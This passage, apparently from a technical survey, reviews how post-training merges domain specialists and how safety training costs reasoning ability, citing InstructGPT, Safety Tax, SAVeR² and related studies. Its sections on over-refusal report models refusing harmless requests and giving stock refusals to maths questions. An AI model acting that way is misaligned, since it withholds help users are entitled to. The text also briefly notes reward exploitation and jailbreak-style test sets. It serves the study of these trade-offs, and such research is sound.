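The joint model did much worse than the other two on one test outside those benchmarks. The researchers asked each model to judge whether its own written reasoning was sufficient to support a correct answer, then checked the verdicts. The average score was 83.3 for the SFT model, 81.0 for the distilled model and 58.1 for the joint model. On IFEval, the joint model scored only 27.5. It had followed the instructions correctly about 94% of the time, so approving everything should have scored much higher. It must have either rejected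 most of its own good work or failed to state a verdict in the required format, which the researchers counted as a rejection. They used only one prompt for this kind of judgement, so it is unclear which happened. When the joint model judged final answers without the reasoning, it scored 73.9, slightly above the SFT model.

### A joint model that fell short

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable view of joint training. The team, from Xiaomi and Peking University, used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, about three billion of which are active for each token. Their domains were mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, where the model repairs bugs in real code repositories in up to 50 turns.

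They measured how much of the gap between the SFT model and each specialist a method closed. For domain $d$, the score is

$$\tilde s_d=\frac{s_d-s_d^{\mathrm{SFT}}}{s_d^{\mathrm{specialist}}-s_d^{\mathrm{SFT}}}.$$

The share of the gap closed is 0 for a model no better than the SFT model, 1 for one that matches the specialist, and above 1 for one that beats it. For example, the SFT model averaged 49.95 on two years of AIME problems and the mathematics specialist averaged 59.22, a gap of 9.27 points. A model trained with RL on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering averaged 55.21, closing 5.26 points, or 57%, of the gap. It had been better at mathematics before the software engineering stage, so forgetting caused some of the shortfall.

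On average across the three domains, training in sequence closed 78% of the gap, joint RL closed 88%, and distillation from the specialists closed 94%. Ma and colleagues attribute joint RL's shortfall to interference between domains.

This measure can make a small difference look large. The mathematics specialist gained only 9.27 points, so a difference of one point in mathematics changes the gap by about 11 percentage points. In instruction following, where the specialist gained 23.52 points, the same difference changes it by about four.

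### How far the studies disagree

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, ran a similar comparison on SmolLM3-3B, an open three-billion-parameter model, using mathematics, code and instruction following. The table applies the formula that Ma and colleagues used to the published scores of all three studies. Gao and colleagues report slightly different percentages because they average the domain scores before dividing.

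| Share of the gap closed | Ma and colleagues, 30B | *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | Gao and colleagues, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 88% | 106% | 46% |
| RL in sequence | 78% | – | – |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 91% | 80% |
| Distillation from several teachers | 94% | 112% | 38%, or 85% after corrections |

In the first two studies, distillation closed about six percentage points more of the gap than joint RL, but the differences in the underlying scores are small. Distillation led by an average of 0.9 points over the three domains in Ma and colleagues' experiment and by 0.4 points over the nine benchmarks in the four-billion-parameter experiment. Its largest lead in any of Ma and colleagues' domains was 1.6 points in software engineering, or eight of 500 tasks, each attempted once. Neither study reports repeated training runs, so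 either ranking could plausibly change in another run.

The studies differ on whether a joint model can match its specialists. In the four-billion-parameter study, the joint model generally did, with fewer prompts per domain. In Ma and colleagues' study, it fell short despite training on roughly as many examples per domain as the specialists. The choice of domains is a likely reason. Mathematics, coding and science call for similar reasoning, and training on one improved the others, whereas Ma and colleagues combined mathematics with instruction following and long software tasks. The models, reward programs and learning rates also differed, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

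The 46% in Gao and colleagues' study is a reason not to treat 88% or 106% as typical. It comes from a baseline that they did not set out to improve.

In each study, some way of combining the same specialists into a model of the same size recovered most of what they had learned, so even the least favourable result is not evidence that the weights cannot hold all the abilities.

### Adding up what the specialists learned

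The cheapest way to combine specialists is model merging, which works directly on their weights and needs no further training. It requires specialists that started from the same model. If $\theta_0$ is the vector of that model's weights and $\theta_i$ those of specialist $i$, the difference $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$ is what training added. Weight averaging and task arithmetic combine $n$ specialists as follows:

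$$\theta_{\mathrm{average}}=\theta_0+\frac1n\sum_i\tau_i,\qquad
\theta_{\mathrm{arithmetic}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i.$$

The developer chooses the strength $\lambda$, usually by testing. Suppose one specialist changed two weights by (0.4, 0) and another by (0, 0.4). Averaging gives (0.2, 0.2), which is half of each change. Task arithmetic with $\lambda=1$ gives (0.4, 0.4), which keeps both in full. But if the second specialist had changed the weights by (−0.4, 0), the two changes would cancel under either method.

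Averaging three specialists keeps a third of each one's changes, and it closed about a third of the gap in the two studies that used three. The match may be partly coincidence, since averaging five specialists closed 48% of the gap, far more than a fifth. Those five had changed many of the same weights in broadly similar directions, so their changes partly reinforced one another.

Task arithmetic did much better on average, but its results varied by domain. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it matched the instruction-following specialist but closed only 73% of the gap in mathematics. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it beat the specialists in four domains but closed only 16% of the gap in coding. Some of that coding shortfall came from merging with the mathematics specialist. Merging just those two specialists raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3 but lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from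 65.0 to 60.4, while merging the coding and agent specialists raised the LiveCodeBench score to 66.5.

The pairwise tests used TIES-merging, a refinement that drops small weight changes. Where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. The model merged this way from all five specialists averaged 61.0 on the nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for joint RL and 61.6 for distillation. A developer who already has the specialists can get nearly the same average without further training.

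### Learning from several teachers

On-policy distillation combines what specialists do rather than what their weights contain. Ma and colleagues describe a procedure with three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on examples from every domain. Copies of that model then go through RL separately, one per domain, and become the teachers. Finally, the original SFT model becomes the student, and each training step works as follows:

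1. The training program draws prompts from the mixture of domains.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt.
3. The program sends the answer to the teacher for that prompt's domain. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer once and computes, at every position, the probability it would have given to the possible next tokens.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

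The loss is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, averaged over the positions in the student's answer:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_d(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_d$ is the teacher for the domain of prompt $x$, $y$ is the student's answer and $|y|$ its length in tokens. In practice, one can run this as ordinary RL with a separate score for every token:

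$$A_t=\log\pi_d(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the score is +0.47, and the update makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it only 0.05, the score is −2.30. An answer of 5,000 tokens therefore receives 5,000 scores, where RL with a right-or-wrong reward would give it one, which helps explain why the student learned quickly. In instruction following and software engineering, the student levelled off near its teachers' scores after 25,000 to 30,000 examples per domain, while joint RL needed 150,000 or more. Those figures leave out the examples used to train the teachers.

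The student also trains on its own answers, which usually causes less forgetting than training on answers from another source. In the same experiment, ordinary SFT on the teachers' answers closed 82% of the gap overall. The SFT student slightly exceeded the teacher in instruction following but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where an early mistake may put the student in situations the teacher's examples never covered.

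It seems to matter whether the teacher started from the same model as the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model, the student's AIME 2025 score ended at 45.6, about where it had started, compared with 51.5 under the specialist. With a version of the loss that used the larger teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, training collapsed and the score fell below 1. Before training, the larger model's probabilities were almost five times as far from the student's as the specialist's were, measured by KL divergence. A stronger outside teacher can still work, though. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B, and the student reached 99% of its teacher's score on the kinds of problems it had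 trained on.

### Why laboratories have adopted it

Several developers of large open models now use this method, and they do not all give the same reason.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a student model with 309 billion parameters from specialist teachers in search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Xiaomi gives two reasons for this approach. One is the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. The other is that earlier methods of combining specialists wasted much of the available training signal. The training loss can also include a reward for a correct final result, which in principle allows the student to surpass its teachers.

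For its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek (2026) kept most of its previous post-training procedure but replaced the mixed RL stage with distillation from more than ten teachers. Some teachers differ in how long they reason rather than in subject. DeepSeek says it made the change because distillation avoids the interference that often lowers performance in mixed RL and weight merging. To make the updates less noisy, it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary instead of only the token the student chose. Ma and colleagues found no such benefit from comparing 64 tokens, which closed 91% of the gap, compared with 94% when they used only the chosen token.

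The Korean company Upstage combined both approaches. Its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes joint RL on reasoning tasks, followed by parallel training of twelve specialists, including separate ones for safety, human preferences and knowing when not to answer. Upstage then merged the twelve through distillation, which it says avoided giving up one domain's best performance for another's. It left out the reward for correct results during distillation. GRPO needs a group of answers to each prompt for comparison, whereas distillation alone needs only one, so the same amount of computing covers many more prompts. Without the reward, the student also can't exploit flaws in it. Upstage accepted that the student would probably not surpass its teachers.

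Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 with RL one domain at a time, then used distillation from strong intermediate versions of the model to recover abilities that training in sequence had damaged. They also report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 learned from nine teacher models, divided by domain and reasoning effort.

These decisions are weaker evidence of interference than they may appear, because separate training has practical advantages even without interference. Ma and colleagues give several. Teams can develop mathematics, coding and search at the same time, each with its own algorithm, reward and software. If a run fails or a reward turns out to be flawed, only that domain has to start again, whereas a joint run would have to restart for every domain. With enough hardware, separate training can also finish sooner, even though it takes more computing time in total.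 In *To Mix or To Merge*, the slowest specialist took 6,404 GPU hours and the distillation 1,452. If every run had the same number of GPUs and the specialists ran side by side, this approach would take roughly four fifths as long as joint training.

Upstage's evaluation compares Solar Open 2 with other companies' models rather than with its own twelve teachers, so it can't show how much of the teachers' ability the merger preserved. Xiaomi has published a comparison between a merged model and its teachers.

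### What distillation still loses

The next table shows some of Xiaomi's results for MiMo-V2-Flash, including the largest drops. The IFBench row comes from Ma and colleagues, and the other rows come from the technical report.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | Best teacher | After distillation | Difference from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
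| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | −2.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 | +4.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 | −3.9 |

The drops of 0.8 and 2.2 are measured against the teachers. The model itself improved on both tests, by 5.6 and 11.3 points, so the drops are not forgetting. In web search, it closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher. That teacher was trained with SFT, while most of the others were trained with RL, so its answers may have been less like the student's own.

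Creative writing did get worse, by 3.9 points. The best available teacher for that test was the student itself before distillation, so the student lost performance it already had. Ma and colleagues' later paper leaves out the writing and web search results because its table covers only domains with RL-trained teachers. Its conclusion that the student matches or exceeds its teachers on most benchmarks is right for those domains, but the full set of results is less favorable.

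A second round of distillation can recover some of the remaining shortfall. After the first round on the 30-billion-parameter model, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled student, then distilled them back into it. This raised the share of the original gap closed from 94% to 99%. The software engineering score fell by only 0.2 points, although they didn't train that domain again.

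Gao and colleagues found a much larger shortfall and traced it to an imbalance in the training signal. Plain distillation from three teachers gave their model an average score of 28.05, below the 28.96 it reached with joint RL. Instruction following suffered most. It supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while those in mathematics and code averaged about 10,500. The loss counted every token equally, so instruction following had almost no influence on the updates. The loss in Ma and colleagues' paper divides by the length of each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. This may be why distillation closed 95% of the instruction-following gap in Ma's study but only 23% in Gao's.

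Before settling on this explanation, Gao and colleagues tested whether the teachers contradicted one another. All three teachers scored the same tokens, and they disagreed strongly on 0.62% of them. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement lowered the student's score by between 0.5 and 0.8 points, so contradictions between teachers were not the main problem. The updates could still interfere with one another, because training on the teachers' different prompts can pull the weights in different directions even when the teachers agree about individual tokens.

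To correct the imbalance, they then gave each domain an equal share of the loss, shifted weight during training towards domains where the student was still far from its teacher, and recalculated the student's probabilities before every update instead of reusing old ones. The average score rose by 3.19 points to 31.24, close to the 31.55 achieved by three separate students, each distilled from one teacher. A change in batch settings accounts for 1.23 points of the gain, and the corrections added about two, with no increase in the size of the model. A developer who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the three abilities were in conflict, when one of them had hardly been trained.

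The tests so far cover the same kinds of tasks as the training. Wang and colleagues tested harder problems. They trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on three mathematics datasets, ranging from school to competition problems, and combined them in different mixtures. The distilled students kept nearly all of their teachers' performance on the easier tests. On competition problems, they scored 11.2 points lower on average than the model did before this training, while joint RL lowered the score by 15.7 points.

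These figures need care for two reasons. The starting model already averaged about 79% on the harder tests, and much of the new training used easier material, so the experiment resembles drilling a strong model on basics more than adding a missing skill. Wang and colleagues also classed a test as close to the training data only if all three specialists stayed above 97% of the starting model's score, so at least one specialist had lost ground on every test in the harder group, which makes an average loss more likely. A stronger check used Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Although this teacher was generally better than the student on the harder tests, the student still fell three points below its own starting score on them.

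Combining skills was harder still. When one teacher covered programming and another covered long documents, the student improved on tests of each skill. But on programming tasks that required reading long documents, it stayed at about its original level, below both teachers. Across three such pairings, students scored 18% to 24% lower than the best teacher on the combined tasks.

Wang and colleagues prevented the losses on harder mathematics by combining a more capable teacher with broader training data. They also tried a form of replay that trains the student to preserve the original model's behaviour. Compared with plain distillation, this raised scores on five of eight tests outside the training range and slightly lowered scores within it. On AIME 2025, the resulting model scored higher than both the original model and the RL specialist that taught it.

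## Adding safety training: from InstructGPT to reasoning models

Teaching a model to refuse requests differs from teaching it mathematics or code because the model has to stop doing some things it can already do. Developers often add this training late, when the model has more abilities to lose. However, the best-known early measurements of such losses come from a model trained to follow instructions rather than refuse them.

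### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked the model's answers to train a reward model for RL. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

RL also made the model worse at reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They worried that people would have a reason to use unaligned models if aligned ones were less capable.

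Their remedy was a form of replay. Alongside the RL updates, they kept training the model to predict text from its original pretraining data. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

$$\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathrm{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The second part is the log-probability that the model $\pi$ gives to pretraining text $z$, and $\gamma$ sets how much it counts. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

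| Test | GPT-3 | RL alone | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Replay reversed the entire drop in scores on SQuAD and HellaSwag and about three quarters of the drop on the other two tests. The contractors liked the resulting answers about as much as before.

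Without worked examples in the prompt, the model with replay did much worse on DROP, scoring 15.2 against GPT-3's 27.5. Nearly all of this decline occurred during SFT. The test compares the wording of the model's answer with a short reference answer, so a correct answer can lose points for being a full sentence. Worked examples show the model which answer format to use. Much of the remaining alignment tax on this test may therefore come from a change in how the model answers by default.

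A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as replay. In the smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value still left losses on SQuAD and DROP, and the reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the KL penalty only measures drift on customers' prompts, whereas the replay term directly penalizes any decline on pretraining text. Replay doubled the training time, but the whole RL run still used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

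This loss came from training the model to follow instructions, not from training it to refuse. The contractors put helpfulness first during training, and InstructGPT gave tips when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store.

### Whether large models pay less

A few months earlier, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had looked for an alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test question, and compared models of up to 52 billion parameters. The added text made small models worse on programming tests but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

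A prompt doesn't change the weights, so interference between weight updates can't explain the small models' losses. These models seem simply to have handled the long prompt poorly. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive alignment training might still weaken other abilities.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RL to make models at Anthropic both more helpful and more likely to turn down harmful requests. Small models got worse on a wide range of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions without worked examples and did as well as before on questions with them. Models that had already learned to program also programmed better after this training. Bai and colleagues concluded that, with almost no exceptions, alignment training does not compromise the abilities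 of large models.

InstructGPT's results are hard to reconcile with that answer. With RL alone, its SQuAD score fell by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion, so the largest model lost the most. A large model can avoid such losses, but its size alone doesn't guarantee that it will. The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. In most of Anthropic's tests, the model picked among given answers or supplied the last word of a passage, while InstructGPT lost most where it had to write an answer. The one Anthropic test on which the large models did not improve, TriviaQA, also requires the model to write its answer. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because both groups used HellaSwag, on which Anthropic's large models improved and the largest InstructGPT model lost three points before replay. The two laboratories also used different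 data, reward models and training stages.

### Averaging the models from before and after

Replay needs the pretraining data, which most people who fine-tune a model don't have. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared replay with methods that need only the weights. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. They then had it write several answers to each prompt, picked the one a reward model scored highest, trained OpenLLaMA on the chosen answers and repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Common-sense reasoning improved at first, then declined too.

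The best simple remedy was to average the weights from before and after this training:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{average}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}.$$

The value of $\alpha$ sets how much of the new training the model keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. At the same reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on changing the weights. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as new training data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which may be why replay did less well here than at OpenAI.

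Averaging reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, since every method that preserved old abilities also lost some reward. Lin and colleagues got a better balance by choosing a separate $\alpha$ for each group of layers. They suggest that both kinds of task use similar features in the lower layers, so blending two versions of those layers can help both.

### Safety training after reasoning training

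By 2025, developers were adding safety training to reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what this did to the reasoning. Their pipeline had two stages:

1. Reasoning training. The researchers did not run this stage themselves but downloaded three finished models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and one that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's reasoning. According to the paper, all three started from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model.
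2. Safety training. The researchers used SFT on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times.

They ran the second stage with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the model's reasoning is always a single sentence saying it should not answer, followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, which another group had made, the model reasons at length about the request before it declines. To measure safety, the researchers asked 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate model count the harmful answers.

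The table follows s1.1 through both stages. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 of 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
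| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal then almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the original Qwen model had been before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning average by only 7.1 points and halved the harmful answers, but they were still nearly twice as common as in the original Qwen model.

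Results for the other two models varied. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by one point, or two questions, and cut its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. LIMO's result is more a failed training run than a trade-off, because the model got worse at reasoning without becoming safer.

### Whether the loss was unavoidable

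Huang and colleagues write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. Their own results give some reason to doubt that it is unavoidable. Training the same model on two different sets of 1,000 refusals lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points in one case and 7.1 in the other, so the loss depends heavily on how the refusals are written. DirectRefusal, the set that caused the larger loss, also produced a much safer model, so this comparison alone does not show that the additional loss was unnecessary.

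The pipeline is also narrow. The second stage included no mathematics or science problems to maintain those skills. It used SFT, and Huang and colleagues say the result may not apply to RL. They were simplifying DeepSeek's procedure for R1, which used RL at this stage and also aimed to refine the model's reasoning. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate that badly damaged smaller models in the medical-calculation experiments described earlier. Rates from different set-ups aren't directly comparable, but it would have been worth testing others before calling the loss unavoidable.

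The lead researcher on *Safety Tax* also worked on one of the replies. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. They asked the model to restate each example's safety reasoning and refusal in its own words. They kept the original text if the restatement was too long or if the model commented on the rewriting task instead of doing it. They then ran SFT with the same settings as before.

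The next table shows results for s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the reasoning model above. Reasoning is the average score on four tests, and safety is the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
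| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the safety examples recovered about 77% of the reasoning ability lost with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. The model could therefore reach nearly the same safety scores while losing less reasoning ability. The original R1-ACT examples contain structured reasoning about whether a request is harmful, yet they reduced reasoning ability almost as much as the one-sentence DirectRefusal examples did, so including reasoning in the safety data isn't enough to protect a model's reasoning.

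Rewriting the DirectRefusal data raised the reasoning average of the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 from 47.0 to 60.1, still below its 68.4 before safety training. It also lowered the share of safe responses from 91.6% to 82.0% on one set of requests designed to get around refusals.

The best result in the paper combined rewriting with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in compressed form. The smaller model reached 98.7% on safety and 59.2 on reasoning, slightly above its reasoning score before safety training. This run also used a lower learning rate, so rewriting may not be the only cause. A matching run on the original data doesn't help separate the two effects, because its safety scores were identical to the untreated model's, which suggests that it hardly learned anything. Still, the successful run is a counterexample to the claim that a trade-off is unavoidable, at least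 for this model and these tests.

Xie and colleagues offer further evidence that unfamiliar text caused the decline in reasoning. They measured how closely a model's answers to mathematics problems resembled its answers before safety training. The model scored 56.6% on reasoning after training on 100 unrewritten examples. With 600, it scored 16.4% and its answers were less like the originals. When they held the total at 600 and rewrote a growing share, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. However, the score for 600 unrewritten examples was 16.4% in the first experiment and 29.0% in the second. Unless the two scores come from different tests, results vary a good deal between runs.

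They also found that a model needs very little safety data to start refusing. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the safety average from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. The model could evidently already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, much as the models Zheng and colleagues studied retained facts they no longer used. If so, most of the thousand examples in the standard datasets barely improved these safety scores but did add to the damage.

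### Reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning together

Another reply, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used RL, which *Safety Tax* had left out. It began with a short round of SFT on 100 harmful requests to teach the model to assess a request before answering. It then ran GRPO on a mixture of safety prompts and ordinary problems in mathematics, code and other subjects. The ordinary problems play a similar role to the pretraining text in InstructGPT, since the model keeps practising old abilities while it learns the new one.

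The safety reward gave the model credit for four things: explicitly assessing the request, keeping harmful content out of both its reasoning and its answer, reaching an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offering something useful when it declined. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but in a weaker sense than for mathematics, where a program compares the result with a known solution. Here GPT-4o graded the responses, using guidelines that another language model had written for each prompt.

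They also corrected the updates by removing the part of the safety gradient that points against the reasoning gradient. The gradient surgery that Yu and colleagues proposed is similar, but it adjusts both gradients when they conflict.

The paper says that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but the accompanying proof promises less. It shows that the total loss of reasoning after $T$ steps is at most

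$$\frac L2\left(s_1^2+s_2^2+\cdots+s_T^2\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the distance that step $t$ moves the weights, and $L$ limits how sharply the reasoning objective can curve. The correction removes the first-order loss and leaves the loss due to curvature. Ding and colleagues had seen mathematics decline in just that situation, with gradients that were nearly perpendicular.

The way the method picks reasoning examples has another weakness. It favours examples whose gradients conflict least with safety, so that the correction removes less of the safety signal. The reasoning skills that conflict most with safety training may therefore get the least protection.

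The method did well when Sun and colleagues tested it on three reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The table gives the models' average scores in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| GRPO with one safety reward | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

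The average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 for the 7B model and from 65.8 to 94.3 for the 14B model. The averages for general ability don't show some of the losses. The 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, and small gains on other tests made up for less than half of that drop. The 14B model lost three points on general knowledge.

Ordinary GRPO, with a single reward for safe responses, lowered scores by 0.9 to 3.8 points. This drop is far smaller than the collapse in *Safety Tax*, although the models and tests differ. Training on the STAR-1 safety dataset also lowered scores much less here than in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, where another seven-billion-parameter model lost 17 points. The size of the safety tax therefore doesn't depend only on the dataset.

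The gradient correction made a modest difference. Without it, the 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the ordinary reasoning problems lowered those scores by 2.5 and 3.6 points, so the simpler method of mixing in old tasks seems to matter at least as much.

Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its score on a test of whether its reasoning correctly identifies the risks in a request rose from 38.0 to 73.0. The MMLU result is weak evidence of whether R1 kept its ability in difficult mathematics or programming.

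### Refusing harmless requests

A model can solve mathematics problems as well as ever and still be less useful because it refuses harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal and test for it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of the harmless requests in XSTest. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, it answered only 49.8% of them after training on DirectRefusal, 49.2% after STAR-1 and 81.2% after R1-ACT. R1-ACT damaged reasoning more than twice as much as STAR-1 did, but caused far less over-refusal. Reasoning damage and over-refusal can evidently vary separately, so a remedy for one may not reduce the other.

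R1-ACT probably caused less over-refusal because it includes harmless requests, paired with reasoning that ends in a decision to answer. When Xie and colleagues trained on only ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, the model learned to refuse without learning when to, and the share of harmless requests it answered dropped to 43.8%.

Over-refusal can also look like lost reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that models repeated stock phrases from the safety data, such as a statement that they should not answer, which they say explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems had so few words in common with the originals. If a model gives a stock refusal to an algebra question, the benchmark counts it as a wrong answer, even though the model may still be able to solve the problem. The scores alone don't show how much of the fall on MATH500, from 81.4% to 10.2% after DirectRefusal,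 came from stock refusals.

SAVeR² reduced over-refusal, but not to its original level. Before safety training, the 7B model refused 4.67% of harmless requests, averaged over three tests. After safety training without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 47.67%. Adding such requests to the training mixture and rewarding the model for recognising and answering them lowered the rate to 22.33%, while the average safety score on two tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1.

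The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without the harmless requests. The nearly level score for general ability therefore seems to come from that version, which refuses almost half of the harmless requests, rather than the better-balanced one.

SafeChain shows the opposite balance. It refused only 2% of prompts in the same over-refusal tests, but was safe on just 59% of harmful requests. A model that refuses more of everything will score better on safety and worse on over-refusal, so either score means little without the other.

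Bai and colleagues had found this conflict in 2022. A reward model trained only to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. This makes sense, because a detailed answer to a harmful request is helpful but not harmless. Reward models trained on both kinds of judgement learned to prefer helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger reward models did better on both, and their performance depended less on the exact mix of the two kinds of training data.

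The conflict therefore comes mostly from the difficulty of telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the prompt makes the difference clear, a model can refuse the harmful requests and answer the others without losing any ability. But some requests are ambiguous. The same question about a poison may come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and if the prompt contains no clue, any fixed response will be wrong for one of them, whatever training method is used.

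OpenAI's deliberative alignment aims to make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Guan and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes it as training a model to reason over explicit safety principles before it makes a safety-critical decision. OpenAI reports that harmful answers and needless refusals both became less common. A model that had only become more cautious would have given fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests, so the result suggests better judgement about which requests to refuse. The result alone does not show whether the model became worse at mathematics or coding.

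### Safety as one specialist among twelve

*Safety Tax* added safety training to a finished reasoning model, but Upstage trained Solar Open 2's safety specialist alongside those in mathematics, code and office work, then merged all twelve of its specialists by distillation. During the merger, the student model trained on its own responses rather than on refusals written by another model. This avoids two of the suspected causes of the safety tax, though Upstage's published comparisons don't show how much difference it made.

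## Fine-tuning that changes safety and honesty without aiming to

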